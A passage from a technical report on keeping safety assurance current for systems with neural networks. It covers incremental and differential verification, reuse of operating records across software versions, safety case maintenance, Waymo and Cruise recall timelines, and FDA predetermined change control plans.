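| Image classifiers, random changes of 10% | 0.57 to 1.05 |

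In the best single case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 because IVAN cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and analysed only 14 of them. Easy properties took slightly longer than before, but this hardly matters because they take so little time. In the worst case, verification took about 75% longer than starting afresh (a speed-up of 0.57).

Ugare and colleagues argue that even the random changes of 2% alter a network more than fine-tuning normally does. If so, verification should also be faster for fine-tuned networks, but the main experiments used rounded or randomly changed weights and so provide little direct evidence. A two- or threefold speed-up also does little for a property that would take far longer than the time limit to verify. With the same time limit, IVAN solved at most four additional properties for any of the rounded image classifiers.

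These methods work only if the new network closely resembles the old one. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes incremental verification as a technique for networks with the same architecture and similar weights. If engineers add a layer, the old branch-and-bound tree doesn't include any of the new units.

An old counterexample can be useful too. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) presents a method that first searches the case where the old network failed. A small change in the weights often leaves a fault in the same place, so the verifier may find it almost immediately. Engineers who retrain a network to remove a fault can use this search to check whether the fault is gone.

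If the weights stay the same but the requirement or the ODD changes, a verifier can reuse facts about the network from earlier proofs. The method in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) stores conflicts, which are combinations of unit states that the solver has ruled out. For example, the two units in the absolute-value network can never both output a positive number, whatever x is, so the verifier can use this conflict in any later proof about the same network.

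Other conflicts depend on the input set. If X contains only positive numbers, the solver may learn that the second unit always outputs 0, which is false once X includes −1. Widening X, which a wider ODD often requires, can therefore invalidate a conflict, though narrowing X never does. Cheng and Yan noticed a similar problem with exact solvers, whose shortcuts can become invalid when the input set grows.

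### Proving that two networks behave alike

Engineers who compress a network usually want the new version to do the same as the old one. They can try to prove this directly, without writing a specification of what the network is for. Two networks f₁ and f₂ are ε-equivalent on a set X if

‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε for every x in X.

Calculating a separate range for each network gives a loose bound on their difference. Interval bounds put the old absolute-value network's output between 0 and 2 and the new one's between 0 and 2.1, so they show only that the difference is between −2 and 2.1. With this method, even two identical copies of the old network would appear to differ by up to 2.

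Differential verification avoids this by calculating bounds on the difference itself. The method in *ReluDiff* (2020) matches each unit of one network with the corresponding unit of the other and works through both networks together. In the example, the hidden units are identical, so their difference is 0. The outputs differ by 0.1 × ReLU(x), which is between 0 and 0.1. Since the old proof shows that y is at most 1, the new output is at most 1.1. Differential verification can therefore supply the bound E that engineers need to extend a proof to a new version of a network, but the bound doesn't cover rounding in the installed program unless the analysis includes it.

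*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) calculated tighter bounds on the difference and made the method much faster. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) developed the method further in a tool called VeryDiff. For ε-equivalence, VeryDiff's median speed-up over existing tools was more than 10-fold in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5-fold in the other.

Tracking the difference between the networks didn't help the team prove that two classifiers always choose the same label. One reason is that a large input region nearly always contains points where the old classifier's scores for two labels are almost equal, and there even a tiny difference between the networks can change the result. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose comparing the labels only where a network is confident. With this weaker property, VeryDiff proved 327% more cases than α,β-CROWN. However, the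 user then has to trust the confidence scores, which can be high even when the network is wrong.

A new network that is proved equivalent to the old one also has the old one's faults. If SMIRK's developers compressed its networks and proved that the new version behaves identically, it would still reject the construction worker. If they retrained the anomaly detector to accept him, they would want to prove that the two versions agree on all inputs except those they meant to change, but for camera images nobody can write down which inputs those are. Differential verification is therefore better suited to compression and rounding than to repairs.

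### Does the old version's record count?

Engineers can repeat a test or a proof for a new version, but they can't repeat years of operation before releasing it. Suppose the old version of a system has responded to 10,000 demands without a failure. By the 3/p rule, this supports a failure probability below 0.03% per demand with 95% confidence. For the same kind of demand, the new version can fail only if the old one would also have failed or the two behave differently, so

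P(new fails) ≤ P(old fails) + P(the versions behave differently).

If a proof of ε-equivalence covers all the inputs that occur in service, and differences smaller than ε do not affect safety, the last term is zero and the whole record still applies after the change. This could work for a small network that engineers have only compressed.

Engineers can also replay the recorded inputs through the new version. If it makes the same decision in all 10,000 cases, it would have had the same clean record. But this doesn't work for a controller whose decisions affect its later inputs, because after one different turn the rest of the recording would no longer apply. The replay is also weak evidence if the team retrained the network on the same recordings.

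It is risky to argue instead that a new version of a learned component must be at least as safe as the old one because the team has only corrected faults. Improving one aspect of the component can make another worse. For example, SMIRK's anomaly detector reduced false detections but made the system miss more pedestrians.

Even when the new version really is at least as good, an assessor can easily draw too much from this. Suppose the target is at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The assessor is 90% confident that the old version fails only once in 10,000 demands, but sees a 10% chance that it fails once in 100. The new version is the same in the good case. In the bad case it is better than the old one, but still misses the target by failing once in 500 demands. It then completes 1,000 demands without a failure:

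| Failure rate assumed for the new version in the bad case | Remaining chance that it misses the target |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100, copied from the old version | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 500, its actual rate | 1.6% |

Assuming that the new version has the old version's failure rates makes the assessor about 3,000 times too optimistic about the remaining risk, even though the new version is never worse. This happens because the improvement makes a bad system harder to detect by testing. A system that fails once in 100 demands almost never gets through 1,000 without a failure, so a clean test would practically rule it out. If the improvement reduces the failure rate to once in 500 demands, the system has a 13.5% chance of passing the same test.

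The conservative Bayesian method described earlier avoids this mistake by putting the doubtful 10% just above the target, which gives 95.7% confidence after the same 1,000 demands. The old version's record can still support confidence in the new version before testing. If an assessor is 95% confident that the old version fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and 95% confident that the new version is no worse, then the new version meets that level with at least 0.95 + 0.95 − 1 = 90% confidence. It then needs the 830 failure-free demands calculated earlier to reach 95% confidence that it meets the target.

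## Does continuous assurance keep pace with change in practice?

Assurance keeps pace with change only if developers can restore justified confidence after a change before the system changes again. In that time, they have to notice the change, work out which claims are in doubt, produce new evidence and have somebody review it. For example, a developer who needs 830 failure-free demands to become 95% confident in a new version has to collect them before the next version replaces it.

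Suppose a carmaker releases new software every 14 days, and its assurance team takes 20 days to assess each release and works on one at a time. When the team finishes the first release on day 20, the second has already waited six days, and each later release waits six days longer than the one before. If the carmaker installs every release on schedule anyway, after a year its cars run the 27th release, but the team has finished only the 18th.

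A second team would stop the backlog from growing, because two teams could finish a release every ten days on average. But each release would still take 20 days, so the next release would replace it before its assurance case was complete. The company could instead hold every release back for 20 days. That is safe unless the release repairs a dangerous fault, in which case the faulty software stays on the road longer.

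Faster proofs shorten only part of the work. If verification takes four of the 20 days, a tool that halves this time by reusing old proofs still leaves 18 days of work. The team could also review only every second release, which gives it 28 days per review, but each review would then cover two sets of changes.

Many changes don't follow a release schedule. Road workers can close a lane overnight, and a car's safety argument may be wrong from that moment. Any measure of how quickly assurance keeps up should therefore start when the surroundings change, not when the company notices.

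To apply this test to a real company, a researcher would need to know when each change took effect, when the developers noticed any problem, when they finished the new evidence and when corrected software reached every vehicle. They would also need to know what happened afterwards, because a team can finish quickly by skipping checks. Public records contain some of these dates for road vehicles, but studies of practitioners mostly measure other things.

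### How engineers maintain safety cases

In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima describe the upkeep of safety cases in industry as manual, error-prone and expensive. The paper is a literature review, though Abeywickrama and colleagues call it a survey. It covers 65 papers from 2000 to 2020, which present 26 methods for keeping a safety case up to date. The team compared the methods using their published descriptions and didn't question practitioners, so the remark about industry is background rather than a result.

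Cârlan and colleagues list 17 of the 26 methods as prone to false alarms, meaning that they mark parts of the argument that the change has not invalidated. These include ENTRUST and the Evidential Tool Bus, both described earlier. False alarms slow assurance because people have to check them. If a reviewer can check five claims a day, a change that affects ten claims should take two days to review, but it takes 20 days if the tool marks 100 claims.

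Fifteen of the methods also find only the parts that a change affects directly and don't follow the effects through the rest of the argument. For the car on the windy road, such a method would mark the network proof after retraining, but not the claim that the car stays on the road. Nine methods give no guidance on how to repair the case. None of the methods deals with a change in the assumptions about the surroundings, such as a wider ODD or a dirty sensor, so an engineer has to check everything that depends on such an assumption by hand.

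de la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2014), in *Survey on Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis in Practice*, did ask practitioners. They advertised a questionnaire in LinkedIn groups and on mailing lists, contacted people they knew, and received 97 usable responses between November 2013 and January 2014. The respondents came from 28 countries and 16 industries, with aerospace the most common. They reported little automation, and insufficient tool support was their most frequent problem. The evidence that changes affected most often was the results of manual checks and tests, which are probably also the slowest to repeat.

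This is an independent study of real practice, but its respondents were volunteers who answered before most safety-critical industries had much experience with neural networks. Respondents rated how often evaluating the consequences of a change takes a long time, on a scale from "never" to "every project". An answer of "most projects" shows that delays are common but not how long they last.

*Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) draws on 14 interviews in Sweden and India about an industrial automation system. It reports that engineers spent an average of 50 to 100 hours a year on change impact analysis, or roughly 3% to 6% of a 1,700-hour working year. That is a modest amount of effort, but whether assurance keeps pace with change depends on elapsed time. An analysis that takes five hours can still delay a release by three weeks if it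 has to wait for a reviewer.

Cârlan and colleagues cite an estimate that changing one line of code in an avionics system takes about a year and costs about a million dollars. The estimate comes from a software security company's website, so it is weak evidence, although it is consistent with the industry's preference for networks with frozen weights.

Companies may already have better data. De la Vara and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of what kinds of documents and code each change involved, based on more than 10,000 impact reports from one power and automation company. If such reports record when each analysis started and ended, they could supply the missing times. Controlled trials could also supply them, and would fit well in two programmes that the US defence research agency DARPA has funded: ARCOS, which aims to automate the review of software evidence, and Assured Autonomy,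 which concerns systems that learn.

### A software update and the school bus

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, provides some real dates. It owns its robotaxis and can update them all, and US law requires it to report safety defects to NHTSA, the road safety agency. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company's own account of its approval process, describes a readiness review before deployment. Monitoring after deployment checks whether the vehicles meet the measures used to approve them, and Waymo writes that it "acts quickly" on safety problems found this way.

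When a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, other drivers have to stop and wait. In late 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed down but then drove on too early, which led to Waymo's first recall over school buses. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a rule to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as an obstacle to the bus and moved the car on.

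The rule about priority vehicles had not changed, so an impact analysis limited to the edited component would have missed the fault. Engineers had to trace the effect from the predictions to the rule, and from the rule to the claim that the car waits for school buses. Most of the methods Cârlan and colleagues reviewed don't trace such effects automatically. Whatever evidence Waymo collected before the release did not expose the problem, so the assurance argument failed first and monitoring second.

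The accident investigators of the NTSB later examined incidents in Austin, Texas, that happened after Waymo had installed its fix. Their account and Waymo's give most of this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software, which reaches most cars in mid-September |
| 22 September | first known case of a car driving on too early |
| October | engineers investigate a rise in such cases and find the cause |
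| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | a Waymo safety committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | further incidents with school buses in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA starts to examine whether the fix worked |

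Waymo took 56 days from the first known case to install the fix everywhere, including 18 days after the committee had approved it. By the time it finished, the fault had been in released software for 89 days. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions. The recall came after the repair, so the date of a software recall can be a poor measure of how long vehicles drove with a fault.

The filing mentions a normal release schedule but doesn't give the interval between releases, which is needed to complete the pace test. It also lists no restriction on driving while engineers prepared the fix. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo faced a demand to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its cars would obey the law. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited 19 documented incidents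 in Austin and asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Such a restriction would have reduced the danger without new software.

Waymo's monitoring had recorded the first case by 22 September, but NHTSA began its investigation because of a media report, according to the agency's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The regulator's own channels were therefore slower than the press, though this doesn't show that Waymo concealed anything, since no collision had occurred.

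### Did the fix restore confidence?

The 56 days count as the time to restore *justified* confidence only if the fix worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened its new query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was fully installed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

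The agency's count needs care. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, whereas the query began about 50 weeks after it. Even if the fix had halved the number of incidents per week, there would have been nearly three times as many after it as before:

50 × 0.5 / 9 ≈ 2.8.

The count therefore shows that the fix didn't remove the problem, but the fix may still have had some effect. The later incidents may also have a different cause, and NHTSA wants to find out whether they do.

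Waymo's reply should be read with the same care. Waymo is cited only if somebody reports the violation, and few school buses run during the summer holidays, so a quiet period from March to November includes fewer relevant encounters than its length suggests. The useful figure would be the number of violations per thousand encounters with stopped school buses, before and after the fix. Waymo reviewed human drivers' rates of passing school buses when it decided on the recall, but the filing doesn't include those rates or Waymo's own.

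Average crash figures can't settle the matter either. When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer told Axios that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. The figure is the company's own and, even if correct, averages over all driving. Encounters with stopped school buses are such a small part of that driving that a serious fault in handling them would barely change the average.

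Restoring justified confidence took 56 days if the fix is adequate. If it is not, confidence had still not been restored by November 2026, after more than 13 months.

NHTSA's *Investigation* PE26001 concerns how the cars behave near schools more generally. It began after a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries, according to Waymo. The crash closely resembles the earlier example of a pedestrian between parked cars, where the verdict depends on how slowly a careful driver would have gone. Updating the software to react faster would not settle what that speed is.

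### Floods and closed freeways

Engineers can restore a safety claim much faster if they give up part of the ODD. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected the water, but the car slowed down and kept driving instead of stopping. That same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on fast roads. Four days later, it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

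The restriction took less than a day because it needed no retraining or new proof about the network. The claim "the car handles floods on fast roads" became "the car does not drive where such floods are likely". The new claim depends on weather information and maps, so it needs evidence that these give enough warning. The restriction also didn't correct the software. When Waymo filed its report on 6 May, it was still working on the final remedy, and NHTSA told it to describe that remedy in an amended report.

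The recall applied to software going back to March 2022, so the weakness was probably not new. Continuous assurance that examines only what each update changed would not have found it, because no update had put the claim in doubt. The network detected the water but the car then responded wrongly, so better perception wouldn't have helped. A review of the requirements might have exposed this fault before any car drove in the rain.

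Another fault took longer to contain. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones. The software had either given priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the closure. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* reports that a Waymo committee began reviewing the problem in late April, after six incidents, and met again in May, after seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area. CBT News counts nine incidents in Phoenix, not six. It dates the first incident to 11 April and the Bay Area incidents to 18 May, after which Waymo restricted freeway driving.

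Waymo decided on this recall on 8 June and began to install new software on 16 June. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, an unofficial copy of the recall record. The three faults compare as follows:

| Fault | From first known event to restriction | From first known event to new software |
|---|---|---|
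| School buses | no restriction in the filing | 56 days, on all vehicles |
| Floods on fast roads | less than a day | not ready after 16 days, when Waymo filed its report |
| Freeway construction zones | about five weeks | 66 days until installation began |

Monitoring detected the construction-zone incidents before the committee's first meeting, so the five weeks were mainly spent deciding. Waymo had imposed a restriction immediately after one incident on a flooded road, but it did not do so after six entries into construction zones. It may have had good reasons, such as seeing the first incidents as isolated failures to read a sign. A rule agreed in advance would remove some of this discretion. For example, the safety case could require the company to keep cars off freeways after a second entry into a closed zone until engineers have found the cause.

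Closed lanes became a problem again in November 2026, when California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The department cited three cars that had entered construction zones and a fourth that had tried to pass a police car slowing traffic. Days later Waymo announced two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. Hale's (2026) *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* counts 11 entries into closed freeway lanes and reports that Waymo has no final remedy.

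Waymo describes the November fault as one that occurs in unusual circumstances, and it may have a different technical cause, so these reports don't establish that the June fix failed. But from a road worker's point of view, the safety claim is the same, that the cars will stay out of closed lanes. If Waymo resumed freeway driving in June because it was confident in that claim, events contradicted it within five months.

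The recall filings are more reliable than a company's publicity, because Waymo submits them under a legal duty and NHTSA can challenge them. They are still Waymo's own account of what it knew and when. They also cover only faults that became public problems. An update that Waymo checked properly and that caused no trouble leaves no recall record, so these cases show how long Waymo took to respond when something went wrong, but not how often its assurance keeps pace with change.

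### Cruise and the missing video

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her as well and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about six metres.

The first failure was in the safety argument. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a car that stays in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or in front of it, and the software assumed this without a reliable check. Similarly, the proof about the windy road still held when dirt had made the sensor inaccurate.

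In November, Cruise recalled its driverless cars to change how they behave after a collision. The recall came about five weeks after one of the cars dragged a pedestrian, which is fairly quick by the pace test. But on 24 October, before the recall, California suspended the company's permits to operate without a driver. The state accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles and said that the company had not initially shown officials the part of the video in which the car drags the pedestrian. Cruise disputed this at the time but later admitted that it had given federal authorities a false report.

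New software could correct the car's behaviour but not the disclosure. A regulator who can't trust a company's incident reports also has less reason to trust its test results, its list of hazards and its claim that the repair works. This matters for UN Regulation No. 185, which will rely heavily on reports from manufacturers after approval. Waymo's school-bus recall raises questions about the company's safety argument, monitoring and repair, but the recall filing describes the cause in enough detail for outsiders to challenge Waymo's conclusions.

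### Approving changes in advance

A developer that finishes its own work in time may still have to wait for a regulator. Suppose a company needs 20 days to test a retrained medical device and the regulator needs another 90 to review it. Even with faster tools, the company couldn't release a new version every month.

Since the end of 2022, US law has let manufacturers of medical devices, including software that uses machine learning, avoid this delay for changes they plan in advance. The manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. Other significant changes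 still need a new review.

For software that looks for pneumonia in X-ray images, a plan might allow retraining on images from additional scanners. It could require each new version to find at least 90% of the cases in a test set, with no loss of accuracy for any age group. Extending the software to a different disease would fall outside the plan. In the earlier example, this approach would reduce the wait from 110 days to 20, because the regulator reviews the method once instead of every version.

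The plan shifts much of the burden onto the acceptance test. Suppose a version that is not good enough has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer tries ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

A manufacturer that often retrains therefore needs stricter limits or fresh test data. It should also report the versions that failed as well as the one that passed. Fresh data would also stop developers from gradually learning what the test contains.

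A plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer makes. If a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat older patients, the software's accuracy can fall without any update. The manufacturer would still need monitoring to notice this, and the hospital would need to know the true diagnoses, which may take weeks to confirm. The most useful evidence would compare devices with and without plans on how often they change, how long each change takes, and how many changes lead to a recall or a measurable loss of accuracy.
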